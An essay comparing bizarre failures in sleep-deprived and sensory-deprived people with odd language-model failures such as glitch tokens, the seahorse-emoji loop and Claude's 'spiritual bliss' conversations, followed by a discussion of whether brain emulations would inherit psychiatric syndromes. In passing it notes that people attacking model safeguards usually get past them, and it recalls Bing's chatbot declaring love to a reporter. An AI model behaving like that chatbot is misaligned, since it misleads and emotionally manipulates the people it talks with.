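Healthy people can also fail bizarrely. In experiments, volunteers went without sleep or normal sight until some of them saw or believed absurd things. These experiments are stronger evidence than choice blindness, in which people make the more modest error of defending a photograph they didn't choose.

### Days without sleep

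*Severe Sleep Deprivation Causes Hallucinations and a Gradual Progression Toward Psychosis* (Waters, Chiu et al., 2018) reviews 21 studies of 760 healthy people who stayed awake for between 24 hours and 11 nights. Researchers kept them reading, talking or playing cards, and walked them about when they grew drowsy. The longest studies are old, because scientists now consider it unethical to keep volunteers awake for more than 48 hours. Symptoms appeared in much the same order across the studies.

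| Time awake | What typically began |
|---|---|
| 24 to 48 hours | Distorted sight, anxiety, irritability, detachment from oneself, a confused sense of time |
| 48 to 90 hours | Complex hallucinations and disordered thinking |
| After 72 hours | Delusions |
| Around the fifth day | A state like acute psychosis, with firm delusions and aggression |

The volunteers at first doubted what they saw, then later accepted it as real and started to explain it. One man thought he might be somebody else and asked his companions, who told him he was just himself. Another became convinced that the other participants were going to stab him in the back with a penknife. In one study, all 12 participants hallucinated the same hat.

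These failures are as odd as anything in the Bing or blue-blazer episodes, and they happened to people with no known brain damage. Only 11 per cent of 350 soldiers had such experiences during 112 hours without sleep, while all 27 students in another study had them within 100 hours. The studies used different questionnaires, interviews and notes, which probably explains part of the difference.

Most of the volunteers recovered after sleeping for roughly half as many hours as they had been awake. In a few people, confusion, low mood or delusional ideas lasted for days or weeks. At least two of the studies had included someone with a history of mental illness.

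### Light without shapes

In the 1950s, psychologists at McGill University paid students to lie on a comfortable bed and do almost nothing. *Changes in Visual Function with Perceptual Isolation* (Doane, 1955) describes 13 male students who spent 46 to 120 hours in a small cubicle. They wore a translucent mask that let in light but no shapes, cotton gloves, and cardboard cuffs that reached past their fingertips. Fans and an air conditioner covered other sounds. The students kept the mask on when they came to the door for meals and when they left to use the toilet, which they could do as needed.

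Nine of the 13 students saw things that were not there. The first visions came after 30.6 hours on average, but one student had them within half an hour and another only after 55 hours. They usually began as streaks or patches of light. Some students went on to see wallpaper-like patterns, then objects, and finally whole landscapes or groups of people. The students had little control over what they saw. When an experimenter asked one to see a bottle of beer, he saw an empty bottle upside down.

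Doane then tried to find which part of the procedure caused the hallucinations. Four more students wore the mask but could walk about, talk and listen to the radio. Two of them hallucinated, one for the first time while on a walk outdoors, so loneliness and boredom were not necessary. Darkness did not work as well as blurred light. When Doane put five hallucinating students in complete darkness, their visions grew more vivid for a few minutes, but within two hours they had vanished in three students and faded greatly in the other two.

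Doane suggested that brain cells become oversensitive when they lose their usual varied input and start to produce patterns of their own. He thought the same process might cause phantom limbs and the visions of patients who wore eye bandages after cataract surgery. This idea fits the predictive-processing account, in which expectation has more weight in the brain's estimate when the signal is poor.

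Much shorter periods of sensory deprivation can have a weaker effect. Daniel, Lovatt and Mason (2014), in *Psychotic-Like Experiences and Their Cognitive Appraisal Under Short-Term Sensory Deprivation*, put 36 people in a dark, silent chamber and, for comparison, in an empty office, for 25 minutes each. Half had scored high on a questionnaire about proneness to hallucinations, and half had scored low. On a scale of perceptual distortions, the high scorers averaged 3.3 on an ordinary day, 5.8 in the office and 10.8 in the chamber. The low scorers averaged 1.2, 2.1 and 4.9.

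Fifteen people described clearly strange experiences, such as insects buzzing, music or coloured lights. Only two saw things like faces or animals. All 15 attributed the experiences to their own minds, unlike the volunteers who believed their delusions after several days awake. In *Predicting Psychotic-Like Experiences during Sensory Deprivation*, proneness to hallucinations again predicted who would have such experiences, and was a better predictor than anxiety.

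### An ordinary room and a panic button

Volunteers may also report what they think an experimenter wants. Orne and Scheibe (1964) tested this by leaving 20 male students alone for four hours in a well-lit room with a desk, a sandwich and birdsong outside. Ten first met an experimenter in a white coat, answered questions about fainting, saw a tray of drugs labelled for emergencies and signed a forbidding release form. Their room had a red alarm button. The other ten were told that they were only a comparison group.

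The first ten became restless, and some said the walls were wavering or objects on the desk were moving. One pressed the button. They did worse than the comparison group on 13 of 14 measures of perception and thinking, although only six of the differences passed a lenient statistical test. Orne and Scheibe thought the cues had changed what the students actually experienced, and that the students were not faking.

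This resembles the imitation confound in language models. People who know how sensory deprivation is supposed to feel may come to feel that way, as a model that has read about madness may write like someone mad. The same problem weakens the McGill results, since the experimenters had told the students to report any "visual images". But expectation does not easily explain why the visions faded in darkness, because most people would expect darkness to make them stronger. Daniel and her colleagues removed the panic button to reduce the influence of expectation and still found an effect.

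### Altered pictures and a flashing cartoon

*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) reports that the alterations that make an image classifier take a gorilla for a school bus also have a small effect on people. Volunteers saw each picture for less than a tenth of a second and chose between two labels. When both labels were wrong, they leaned towards the one that the alteration favoured. The bias was clear only when they answered quickly.

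In 2023, Veerabadran and colleagues showed people two altered copies of the same picture, which had no cat in it, and asked which was more like a cat. Even with as long as they liked to look, people picked the copy altered towards "cat" only slightly more often than chance. The effect is much weaker than in classifiers, which may change their answer completely after this kind of alteration.

In December 1997, an episode of the Japanese television cartoon *Pokémon* had a stronger effect. It alternated red and blue light 12 times a second for about four seconds, and 685 children went to hospital. According to *Case of convulsive seizure developing during electroretinographic recordings*, 76 per cent of the viewers who had seizures had never had one before.

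Some of the children who had seizures while watching Pokémon were probably predisposed. HealthDay's *Epilepsy Predisposed Kids to Pokémon Seizures* reports a follow-up in which many of those who had further seizures already had epilepsy, while others developed it later. However, a 1998 study cited in *Photo-Dependent Reflex Seizures* concluded that healthy young people may have a hidden sensitivity to flicker. *Photic and pattern induced seizures* (Harding, Erba and colleagues, 2005) estimates that light causes seizures in about 1 in 4,000 people aged 5 to 24.

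The broadcast shows that a brain with no diagnosed fault can fail abruptly after a few seconds of input that the viewer would call mildly unusual, although the failure was a seizure and not a false belief. Japan responded by changing the input. Broadcasters there now have to limit flashes and saturated red flicker, as *Stroboscopic light stimulation safety within and beyond laboratory settings* describes.

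### Words that training missed

A few model failures seem to have no clinical match. The best known began with the list of tokens, or pieces of text, that a model can read. Developers choose this list before training the model, and many use a method called byte-pair encoding. The method starts with single characters and repeatedly joins the pair that occurs side by side most often in a large sample of text. If "l" and "o" are the most common neighbours, they become "lo", which may later join "w" to make "low". The process stops when the list reaches a chosen length, about 50,000 tokens for OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3.

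Each token on the list has its own row of numbers, which the network receives in place of the written word. After each piece of training text, the program adjusts the row *e*<sub>i</sub> for token *i* by

*e*<sub>i</sub> ← *e*<sub>i</sub> − η ∂*L* / ∂*e*<sub>i</sub>,

where *L* is the penalty for poor prediction and η is a small step size. If the text never contains token *i*, changing its row makes no difference to the penalty, so the derivative is zero. The row stays close to its random starting values, and the network never learns what to do with it.

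In February 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins described dozens of tokens in OpenAI's models that behaved as if this had happened. When they asked ChatGPT to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp", the example in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, it answered "distribute". Other strings produced evasions or insults. Several were usernames from a Reddit forum whose members count upwards together, one number per post. Most likely, the text sample developers used to make the token list included the forum, but the text they used to train the models mostly did not.

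OpenAI's later models use different token lists, so those strings no longer affect them. But in 2024, Sander Land and Max Bartolo searched many models for the underlying cause, tokens that had barely appeared in training, and found such tokens to be common. Developers can now run such a search before release, or build the token list from the same text they use for training.

Neither word blindness nor conduction aphasia would make a person lose one username, say "distribute" instead and keep the rest of the language. Word blindness, caused by damage near the back of the left half of the brain, leaves a person unable to read, though often still able to write. It affects written words in general, and many patients can still work out a word slowly from its letters. A person with conduction aphasia, who has trouble repeating what others say, may fail on unfamiliar words but usually produces something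 that sounds similar. A healthy person can repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp" on first hearing because it is made of familiar sounds, whereas to the model it was a single unfamiliar unit with no parts.

Tokens also cause trouble with familiar words. In 2024, many models miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry". A model may receive that word as one token or a few, and either way must have learned its spelling separately. People have a mild version of the problem and often miss the F in "of" when counting the Fs in a sentence. But they can go back through the letters, while a model can do something similar only by writing the word out one letter at a time.

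### The seahorse emoji

In September 2025, people noticed that ChatGPT could get stuck when they asked it whether there was a seahorse emoji, which did not exist. The model would say yes, print a tropical fish, correct itself, print a horse, and go on through shells and other animals, sometimes at great length. Models from other companies also said the emoji existed.

The programmer Theia Vogel looked for the cause in an open model, Llama 3.3. She took the model's last step, which turns activity into a score for every token, and applied it to earlier layers. Partway through, the activity pointed towards "sea", "horse" and an emoji, much as it does towards "fish" and an emoji when the model is about to print a fish. The score for token *i* is

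*s*<sub>i</sub> = *u*<sub>i</sub> · *h*,

where *h* is the activity and *u*<sub>i</sub> is the token's row in the output table. The table had nothing that could complete a seahorse emoji, so the highest score went to the nearest thing available. The model then had a fish in its own text, after a promise of a seahorse, and correcting the mistake was a likely way to continue. The correction led to another attempt with the same gap in the table.

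Many people online also say they remember a seahorse emoji, and the model may have learned the mistake from them. The loop is harder to match in people. In a tip-of-the-tongue state, someone is sure they know a word, can often give its first letter, and keeps thinking of wrong ones. The model's activity was similarly close to a target it could not produce. But the person's word, unlike the emoji, exists and usually comes back later. The person can also reject a wrong word silently, while a model that answers without private reasoning has to write out its attempt before it can react to it.

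Perseveration, common after frontal damage, means repeating a response after it has stopped being appropriate. Some patients keep sorting cards by an outdated rule even while saying that they are wrong. But they give the *same* response, whereas the model kept trying new animals. People with conduction aphasia behave more like the model, since they may make several attempts at a word, such as "trep" and "tretzel" for "pretzel". Their attempts often improve because they have a real word to aim at.

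No patient shows all of this together, but each step is fairly easy to follow, starting from a common false memory. The failure is odd mainly because the model has a fixed output table and doesn't rehearse its answer silently. Later models may get the question right only because so many people have written about it.

### Two models left to talk

The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also says that conversations between language models turn into "extremely strange gibberish". Its example is the Infinite Backrooms, a collection of long exchanges between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 3. The transcripts are curated and come from one project, so they are poor evidence of how often this happens.

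Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, gives more systematic evidence. When two copies of the model talked with no set task, nearly all of the conversations turned to philosophical questions about consciousness. Within 30 turns, most had moved on to cosmic unity, thanks and praise, sometimes in Sanskrit or strings of emoji, and some ended in near-empty messages. Anthropic called this pattern a "spiritual bliss" attractor. It also appeared in about 13 per cent of tests in which the model had been given a task or role, including harmful ones.

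Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes a blog, suggested that a slight leaning in the model grows because each copy responds to the other's leaning. A toy calculation shows how this could work. Let *x*<sub>t</sub> be the strength of a theme at turn *t*, *a* the share of it that the next reply carries on, and *b* the little that the model adds each time:

*x*<sub>t+1</sub> = *a x*<sub>t</sub> + *b*.

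The theme settles at *b* / (1 − *a*). Suppose *b* is 0.05. With a human partner who often changes the subject, *a* might be 0.5, and the theme settles at 0.1, too low for anyone to notice. With a second copy that goes along with the theme, *a* might be 0.95, and the theme rises toward 1.0, reaching about 0.79 after 30 turns.

Models may also be poor at detecting when another model's writing has gone wrong. The supplement mentions an observation by Christoph Heilig of the University of Munich that other models judged some bad prose by GPT-5 delightful. If two models share a preference that people lack, neither will flag the style as it becomes stranger.

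A *folie à deux* is the natural human comparison for two copies of Claude talking to each other, but one of the two people usually has the delusion first. The shared hat in the sleep studies came from exhausted people, whereas Frederic Bartlett's early twentieth-century experiments involved healthy ones. He passed a story from person to person, each retelling it from memory, and it drifted steadily because everyone made similar changes. However, his stories became shorter and more conventional, while the models' conversations became more peculiar. Two healthy people would also eventually stop talking to eat, and neither copy of Claude had any such reason to stop.

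### How far each system has to go

Yudkowsky and Soares say that models look inhuman in "even mildly strange and extreme situations". Judging by behavior alone, models do seem to start behaving strangely under milder conditions than people do.

| Failure | What set it off | Who was affected |
|---|---|---|
| Delusions in healthy people | About three days without sleep | Some volunteers |
| Hallucinations in the McGill cubicle | 30.6 hours of blurred light, on average | 9 of 13 students |
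| Strange perceptions in a dark, silent chamber | Up to 25 minutes | 15 of 36 people |
| Seizures from a cartoon | Four seconds of flashing light | A small share of viewers |
| Nonsense after a glitch token | One string of letters | Potentially every copy of the affected model |
| The seahorse loop | One short question | Models from several companies |
| Spiritual talk between copies of Claude Opus 4 | About 30 turns | Most of the conversations |

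The middle column mixes hours, letters and turns, which cannot be converted into one another. A model does not get tired, and a day's pause between two messages has no effect on it unless the software adds the time. The glitch token was an input that GPT-3 had no means of breaking into parts, and a person cannot receive an input that their senses are unable to break down in this way.

The training penalty, −ln *p*, also measures how unusual a text is for a model, where *p* is the probability the model gave the text. A string with a probability of one in a billion scores 20.7. Nobody can calculate a comparable number for a person's 30 hours in a translucent mask. Even among models, the measure would not rank these failures well, because the glitch token was extremely rare in training, while the seahorse question used ordinary words in an ordinary order.

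"SolidGoldMagikarp" therefore seems like a mild disturbance only to a human reader. It was further from anything in the model's training than a week without sleep is from a volunteer's experience, since everyone has at least been tired. Unfamiliar input does not explain the seahorse emoji failure. A person who falsely remembers the emoji might search a phone for it, fail to find it and feel puzzled, but would not send a friend forty wrong animals. The seahorse failure is the clearest case here of an intact model failing bizarrely in nearly normal circumstances, and the evidence from healthy people in such circumstances includes nothing as strange.

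Models are also tested much more widely than people. Hundreds of millions of users try things on chatbots and publish the oddest results, while the McGill cubicle held a few dozen students. People who deliberately attack a model's safeguards usually get past them, but their success doesn't show how often the model fails in ordinary use. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so an input that breaks one copy will tend to break them all. The 1997 cartoon reached millions of viewers but harmed only a small fraction, because brains differ and most were not sensitive to the flashes.

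## Whether emulated brains would develop the same syndromes

Engineers could copy a brain emulation as easily as a language model, but its organisation would come from one person's brain. If neurological and psychiatric syndromes come from how brains are organised, an emulation should be vulnerable to them too. No human emulation exists to test this, so the evidence comes from patients, simulations of pieces of brain, and the mistakes engineers would probably make in copying a brain.

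### Brain emulation in 2026

The largest complete wiring maps are of fruit flies. In *A connectomics milestone* (3 September 2026), Google Research presented a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, made with the Janelia Research Campus, and called it the largest brain map to date. A fly's brain has about 140,000 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain. Researchers have mapped only fragments of mammal brains. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre containing about 120,000 neurons. The largest human piece contains roughly 16,000, and people have fully checked the tracing of 104 of them. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* gives a 2023 estimate that mapping all 70 million neurons of a mouse would cost 200 to 300 million dollars for the images and another 7 to 21 billion for people to correct the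 tracing. Better software should reduce the cost of correction considerably.

To simulate a brain from its wiring map, researchers have to add the properties the map leaves out. Mineault describes a 2024 simulation of the whole fly brain by Philip Shiu and colleagues. They gave every neuron the same threshold and timing, and set the strength of each connection by multiplying its number of contacts by a single constant, which they found by trial and error. Even so, when they switched on the cells that taste sugar, the activity reached the neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts. The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* reports that a model of the fly's visual system correctly predicted which neurons in living flies respond to different sights. But most published models had dealt with simple functions that researchers already understood.

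In early 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, announced that it had "uploaded" a fly and released a video of its brain model making a simulated body walk. Bing Wen Brunton and her team at the University of Washington responded with what they called a digital sphinx. They connected the wiring of a nematode worm, which has about 300 neurons, to a simulated fly body and successfully used rewards to train the combination to walk. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* explains that this kind of training can produce realistic movement whatever brain is connected to the body. Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, agreed that the company had not made a full copy of a fly.

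The sphinx would presumably not break down as a fly does, because a model that behaves correctly without the right organisation doesn't inherit the original's susceptibilities. Zanichelli and colleagues want researchers to judge emulations partly by how they respond to controlled disturbances, and damage is an obvious one to try. If the same cells are removed from a fly and from its model, both should lose the same ability. If damage that causes a syndrome in people also caused it in a human emulation, that would be evidence that the emulation was a good copy.

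The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (May 2026) reports estimates of three to eight years for full emulations of a fly or a young zebrafish, and a few decades for a human.

### The inheritance argument

Krzanowski and Krzanowski (2023), in *Does whole brain emulation entail the emulation of mental disorders?*, complain that writers on emulation have mostly asked whether it is feasible and have barely discussed whether emulations could become ill. One of them is a philosopher and the other a psychiatrist. Their argument, widened to cover neurological syndromes, runs as follows:

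1. A person's susceptibility to a syndrome depends on how their brain is organised.
2. A faithful emulation keeps that organisation.
3. A faithful emulation is therefore susceptible to the same syndromes.

In their own version of the argument, all mental functions are functions of the brain, the human brain is prone to mental disorder, and an emulation reproduces all the brain's functions, including this proneness to disorder. To show how common mental disorder is, they cite a figure of 21 per cent for American adults with a mental illness in 2020. They mean the emulation of a healthy brain, since a copy of an ill one would plainly be ill.

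The second premise is true by definition, because an emulation that changed the brain's organisation would not be faithful. This makes the argument hard to refute but limits what it tells us about emulations that engineers might build. The first premise is empirical and has good support for brain damage. Strokes in the right hemisphere lead different people to deny that they are paralysed, and cutting the corpus callosum has much the same odd effects from one patient to the next. People who hope to use emulations in medicine also rely on this premise. The Allen Institute expects emulations to help researchers understand Alzheimer's disease, addiction and psychiatric disorders, which they could hardly do if they were immune to them.

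Susceptible emulations would not necessarily become ill, though. The 21 per cent had lives that included bereavement, alcohol, unemployment and chronic pain, and how often emulations became ill would depend on what their lives were like.

Krzanowski and Krzanowski also name the flaws that people introduce when they build anything as a source of disorder, but leave them aside. For early emulations, these flaws are probably more important than inherited susceptibilities, because a copying mistake would be present from the moment the emulation started, while a healthy volunteer's susceptibilities might never cause a disorder.

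### Illness that begins outside the neurons

Some syndromes have causes that an emulation would not contain unless somebody added them. It would have no blood vessels to burst or block, so it could not have a stroke in the ordinary sense. It could not develop Korsakoff's syndrome by drinking, because it would not run short of thiamine. An infection, an underactive thyroid or the bodily changes after childbirth can each bring on psychosis by acting on the brain through the body.

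An emulated brain would still respond to damage as a biological brain does. If a computer holding part of the right hemisphere failed, the rest of the emulation would be in the same position as the surviving tissue in a stroke patient's brain. The emulation might well deny that anything was wrong, so engineers could not rely on its complaints to find the fault. But they could restore the missing part from a backup, which neurologists cannot do for a patient.

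Leaving out the body's chemistry does not protect an emulation either, because a brain that lacks a hormone can become ill. A simulated brain without thyroid hormone would be like that of a patient with no thyroid, who becomes slow, depressed and sometimes deluded. Engineers would have to at least hold each substance at a healthy level, and the levels of some, such as the stress hormone cortisol, normally rise and fall over the day. Sandberg and Bostrom think this is manageable. They estimate that the body contains 2,000 to 2,500 small chemical compounds, whose levels mostly change over seconds or more slowly, so modeling them would be simple compared with modeling the brain.

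The effects of sleep loss are harder to predict. Tiredness depends partly on substances that build up in the brain during waking hours, so an emulation without them might never feel sleepy. Researchers have not settled what sleep does for neurons, so it is unclear whether such an emulation could stay awake for a week without the delusions that sleepless volunteers developed.

The objection about bodies and chemistry therefore limits the inheritance argument but doesn't defeat it. Much of what the objection rules out is the usual trigger of a syndrome, and faults in the emulation could trigger the syndrome instead.

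### Lost connections

The corpus callosum contains about 200 million axons, the long fibres that carry a neuron's signals. If each comes from a different neuron, they belong to

200 million / 86 billion ≈ 0.23 per cent

of the neurons in the brain. A scan could therefore capture everything else, score nearly 99.8 per cent, and still produce a split-brain patient. It would easily pass the test that Zanichelli and colleagues use for calling a model "whole brain", which is that it includes at least 90 per cent of the neurons. In fact it could include all of them, because the missing parts are fibres and the cells they come from would still be there.

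A loss so neatly concentrated may sound contrived. If the errors fell at random, the callosum would lose 0.23 per cent of its axons like everything else, and nobody would notice. But tracing errors would not fall at random, because a long axon gives the software more chances to lose it. Suppose the sections are 30 nanometres thick and the software loses an axon with probability *p* each time it follows it from one section to the next. An axon of length *L* then survives intact with probability

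(1 − *p*)<sup>*L* / 30 nm</sup>.

| Length of axon | Intact if one step in a million fails | Intact if one step in ten million fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 96.7% | 99.7% |
| 1 centimetre | 71.7% | 96.7% |
| 10 centimetres | 3.6% | 71.7% |

An axon that crosses from one hemisphere to the other is roughly 10 centimetres long. At one failure in a million, nearly all the local wiring would be right, but only about 7 million of the 200 million callosal axons would be connected end to end. That figure holds only if nobody repairs the breaks and every axon is equally easy to follow. Many long axons have a thick insulating sheath that makes them easier to trace, and in a bundle of parallel fibres, software could often guess which loose ends belong together. It is unclear whether 7 million scattered axons would be enough to coordinate the hemispheres, because the patients whose hemispheres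 stayed well coordinated after surgery had an unbroken strip at the back of the callosum.

Other long connections would be at risk for the same reason, including the pathways that Pacella and colleagues found disconnected in patients who deny that they are paralyzed. Engineers might miss these disconnections if they only talked to the emulation, since split-brain patients converse normally. The engineers would have to flash pictures to one side of the emulation's visual field, as Gazzaniga did with patients.

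Some much smaller losses could still do harm. A healthy person has roughly 70,000 neurons, less than a millionth of the brain's total, that make orexin, a signalling molecule that helps keep the brain awake. People with narcolepsy, who fall asleep suddenly and often hallucinate as they do so, have usually lost most of these neurons.

### Wrong chemical settings

A connection that is present can still have the wrong strength. Many brain chemicals, including dopamine and orexin, adjust whole groups of cells at once more than they carry messages from one cell to another. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom counted about ten major transmitters and more than 200 of these modulators, and expected researchers to discover more. They thought an emulation would probably have to include all of them, because modulators affect mood, consciousness, learning and perception. Researchers discovered orexin only in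 1998. If engineers had been able to build an emulation a year earlier, it would have left out orexin and might have been narcoleptic for reasons they could not have worked out.

*The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched*, which contains the report's revised summary, states that modulators such as hormones and small proteins are even harder to record than electrical activity, and that most brain models still leave modulation out.

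Drugs and some diseases show what a wrong setting in an emulation could do, because they change a setting while leaving the wiring alone. Dopamine drugs make some patients with Parkinson's disease gamble compulsively. In 2007, Josep Dalmau and colleagues described a disease in which the immune system attacks NMDA receptors, which ketamine also blocks. It often strikes young women with no psychiatric history, who become paranoid or hear voices within days or weeks and later have seizures. Many recover well once treatment stops the attack. An emulation with its NMDA receptors set too low would probably resemble one of these patients, and engineers who knew the disease would know to check that setting.

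Settings that govern learning could also be wrong or missing. If the emulated synapses never changed, the emulation could hold a thought in mind but would keep nothing afterwards, like H.M. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that an emulation meant to run for only a few days could leave out the growth of new neurons, though it would lose truly long-term memory. They also expect an emulation to have a small gap in its memory from just before the scan, because scanning would probably lose whatever the brain was storing only as ongoing activity. People who wake from a concussion often have a similar gap. An emulation with amnesia would not necessarily confabulate, because patients who do have usually also lost the ability to check their memories. If that ability was copied correctly, the emulation should say that it does not remember.

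### Simulated seizures

Epilepsy is the syndrome for which simulations already give direct evidence. In a healthy cortex, cells that excite their neighbours are in balance with cells that inhibit them. In 2000, Nicolas Brunel analysed a model network in which every cell received 1,000 excitatory connections and 250 inhibitory ones. Each excitatory signal raised the cell's voltage by 0.1 millivolts, and each inhibitory signal lowered it by *g* times as much. If all the connected cells fired once, the total effect on the cell would be

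1,000 × 0.1 − 250 × 0.1 × *g* = 100 − 25*g* millivolts.

With *g* at 5, this is −25 and the network damps itself. The cells fire irregularly and out of step, as they do in a waking animal. With *g* at 3, it is +25, more than the 20 millivolts a cell in the model needs to fire. Each round of firing then sets off the next, and almost the whole network fires together at a high rate. Nobody can determine *g* from a wiring map, and a single constant fitted by trial and error, like the one in the fly simulation, would not guarantee the right balance in every part of a human brain.

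More realistic models behave similarly. In 2015 the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort led by Henry Markram, simulated a small piece of rat cortex with about 31,000 neurons. Changing the level of calcium around the simulated cells, which alters how reliably synapses pass on signals, switched the tissue sharply between scattered firing and synchronised bursts. This shows how a small error in the chemistry could change how the whole tissue behaves, although the bursts are not seizures.

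Viktor Jirsa and colleagues in Marseille build models of individual patients' brains to help surgeons find where seizures start. They use scans to divide the brain into regions and to estimate how strongly the regions connect, then treat each region as a single unit. In the simplest version, a region on its own follows two equations,

d*x*/d*t* = 4.1 − *x*<sup>3</sup> − 2*x*<sup>2</sup> − *z*,  τ d*z*/d*t* = 4(*x* − *x*<sub>0</sub>) − *z*,

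where *x* is the region's activity, *z* is a slow process that ends a seizure and allows the next, and τ is large. The number *x*<sub>0</sub> sets how excitable the region is. Working out where both rates are zero shows that the region can rest quietly only if *x*<sub>0</sub> is below about −2.06. With *x*<sub>0</sub> at −2.2 it stays quiet. With *x*<sub>0</sub> at −2.0 it has one seizure after another, although nothing else has changed.

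In 2023, the team tested such models on recordings from 53 patients, 25 of whom had undergone surgery. Among those whose seizures had stopped, only about 3 per cent of the regions that the model identified as sources of seizures lay outside the removed tissue. Among those who still had seizures, the figure was 41 per cent. The models evidently capture something true about particular brains. They are weaker evidence about emulations, because Jirsa's team designed the equations to produce seizures and each unit represents many millions of neurons. Brunel's network is better evidence about emulations, because he built it to study normal firing.

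An epileptic emulation would be easy to diagnose. Engineers could compute the electrical signals its activity would produce at the scalp, and a neurologist would recognise a seizure in them. To treat the seizures, the engineers could slightly strengthen the inhibitory synapses, which is roughly what several epilepsy drugs do.

### Missing input and phantom limbs

Neurons tend to adjust their sensitivity to keep their activity near a usual level. Suppose a cell's activity is its sensitivity multiplied by its input, and the input is normally 10 units of signal and 1 of noise. At a sensitivity of 1, the activity is 11. If the signal disappears, the activity falls to 1, and the cell gradually raises its sensitivity to 11, which brings its activity back to 11, now produced entirely by noise.

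In 2013, David Reichert, Peggy Seriès and Amos Storkey modelled Charles Bonnet syndrome, in which people who have lost much of their sight see detailed patterns, figures or faces and usually know that these are not real. They used a small network that had learned to recognise simple images. After they cut off its input and let its units readjust, it began to produce images of its own. Doane had proposed a similar explanation for what his masked students saw. An emulated brain whose neurons adjusted in this way would probably hallucinate too if it had no simulated eyes.

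Most people who lose an arm or leg continue to feel it, and many feel pain in it. One explanation is that the parts of the brain that represent the limb remain active without it. Some people with complete spinal cord injuries feel a phantom body below the injury, with its legs in a different position from their real ones. An emulation with no body might feel an entire phantom body. V. S. Ramachandran found that some amputees with a painfully clenched phantom hand felt it open when a mirror made their good hand appear in its place. Engineers could supply the missing signals to an emulation directly.

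Sensory signals would also have to reach the emulation on time. Sandberg and Bostrom expect that early emulations may run more slowly than real brains, which would put a robot body out of step with the brain controlling it. In 1999, Sarah-Jayne Blakemore and colleagues had people use a robot to stroke their own palms. When the robot delayed each stroke by up to three-tenths of a second, the touch tickled more, as another person's touch does. Patients with schizophrenia sometimes insist that someone else is moving their limbs, and a body out of step with its brain might give an emulation some of the same experience.

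### Whether an emulation without a body would go mad

Writers on emulation disagree about how serious the lack of a body would be. The Conversation's *Silicon soul* argues that an uploaded mind with silent sensory neurons would be like a subject in Donald Hebb's sensory deprivation experiments at McGill. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* also assumes that an emulated brain will need an emulated body in a simulated environment.

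The usual reply is that paralysed people stay sane. Someone with a high spinal injury cannot move or feel most of their body and is often unhappy about it, but does not lose touch with reality or the ability to communicate. The best evidence comes from people with locked-in syndrome, who are fully conscious but can usually move only their eyes. In a 2011 survey by Marie-Aurélie Bruno and colleagues, 47 of the 65 who rated their wellbeing said they were happy. Happier people may have been more likely to respond, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a mind needs a working body to stay sane.

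However, these people still see and hear, which the McGill students could not do properly. Doane's students hallucinated while wearing the mask, even when they could walk about. Paralysed people also keep the nerve that carries signals from the heart and gut to the brain, because it bypasses the spinal cord, and their blood still carries hormones to the brain. Nobody has studied a person who lost all of these at once and could report what it was like.

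The two sides are therefore partly talking about different emulations. An emulation with simulated sight, hearing and body chemistry but no working limbs would resemble a paralysed patient, and there is good reason to expect it to stay sane. One with no simulated body or senses would be more deprived than any volunteer in the deprivation experiments, and some hallucination seems likely within days. Sandberg and Bostrom similarly think an emulation could function for a short while without a body or surroundings. But they cite experiments in which deprivation damaged thinking and perception within a few days, and they regard a body and communication as important in the long run.

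They also raise the milder problem that the spinal cord learns, so an emulated brain attached to a standard simulated cord might need months of its own time to gain control of its body. Until then it would be more or less paralysed. It should at least know that it was paralysed, since people with spinal injuries do not normally deny their paralysis, because the parts of the brain that would notice it are undamaged.

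### Sandberg, Bostrom and Hanson on disturbed emulations

The 2008 report treats most of these problems as technical. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguishes a high-fidelity emulation from a distorted one, which could do most of the original person's intellectual work but would have significantly non-human dispositions. He also suggests that people might adjust an emulation's motives with the digital equivalent of psychoactive drugs. A doctor could use this control to calm a psychotic emulation, but an owner could also use it to keep a healthy one docile.

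Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, starts with the treatment of emulated animals. His rule, as BioEdge quotes it, is to assume that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original and to treat it accordingly. He proposed, for instance, giving virtual mice virtual painkillers. The rule implies that a disturbed human emulation's distress should count as a patient's would, even if engineers regard it as a software fault. It also makes some attractive remedies harder to justify, such as testing ten treatments on ten copies of a psychotic emulation and deleting the nine that did worse, because each copy would count as a patient.

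Robin Hanson, an economist who took part in Sandberg and Bostrom's 2007 workshop, focuses more on which minds people would choose to copy. In *The Age of Em* (2016) he imagines an economy in which most workers are copies of a thousand or fewer exceptionally productive people. Employers would have good reason to avoid anyone prone to disabling illness. Hanson also expects many copies to work for a few hours and then stop, which would leave little time for exhaustion or isolation to affect them. He thinks minds that run for much longer would gradually become rigid and have to retire.

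Selection on that scale would lower the rate of known illnesses, but copies of the same person would share any remaining vulnerability. For example, a million copies would either all be sensitive to the flashes in the *Pokémon* cartoon or all be safe from them.

### What clinical knowledge offers

If an emulation went wrong in one of these ways, engineers could draw on more than a century of medical experience. Suppose one started up and insisted that its motionless left arm was moving. A neurologist would suspect a fault in the right hemisphere, ask for checks on the pathways that such patients have usually lost, and perhaps try the simulated equivalent of cold water in the left ear. Engineers could also test the original person before the scan, which would give them a baseline that doctors seldom have for patients.

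Language models have no comparable record of past cases with known causes and outcomes, so nobody could consult one when Bing's chatbot declared its love to a reporter. Researchers have since learned a good deal about directions and features inside models, but these findings carry over less dependably from one network to another than findings about brains do from one patient to another. Removing one block of weights produced symptoms in small models but none in a larger one, whereas Broca's observations of patients in the 1860s still help doctors interpret strokes.

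Doctors can often predict the effects of a stroke from its location, but many psychiatric disorders have no known site, and psychiatrists still disagree about where to draw the lines between them. An emulation with a missing pathway would therefore be manageable, but one that became depressed six months after it started would puzzle doctors much as a depressed living person does, even though they could examine every synapse.
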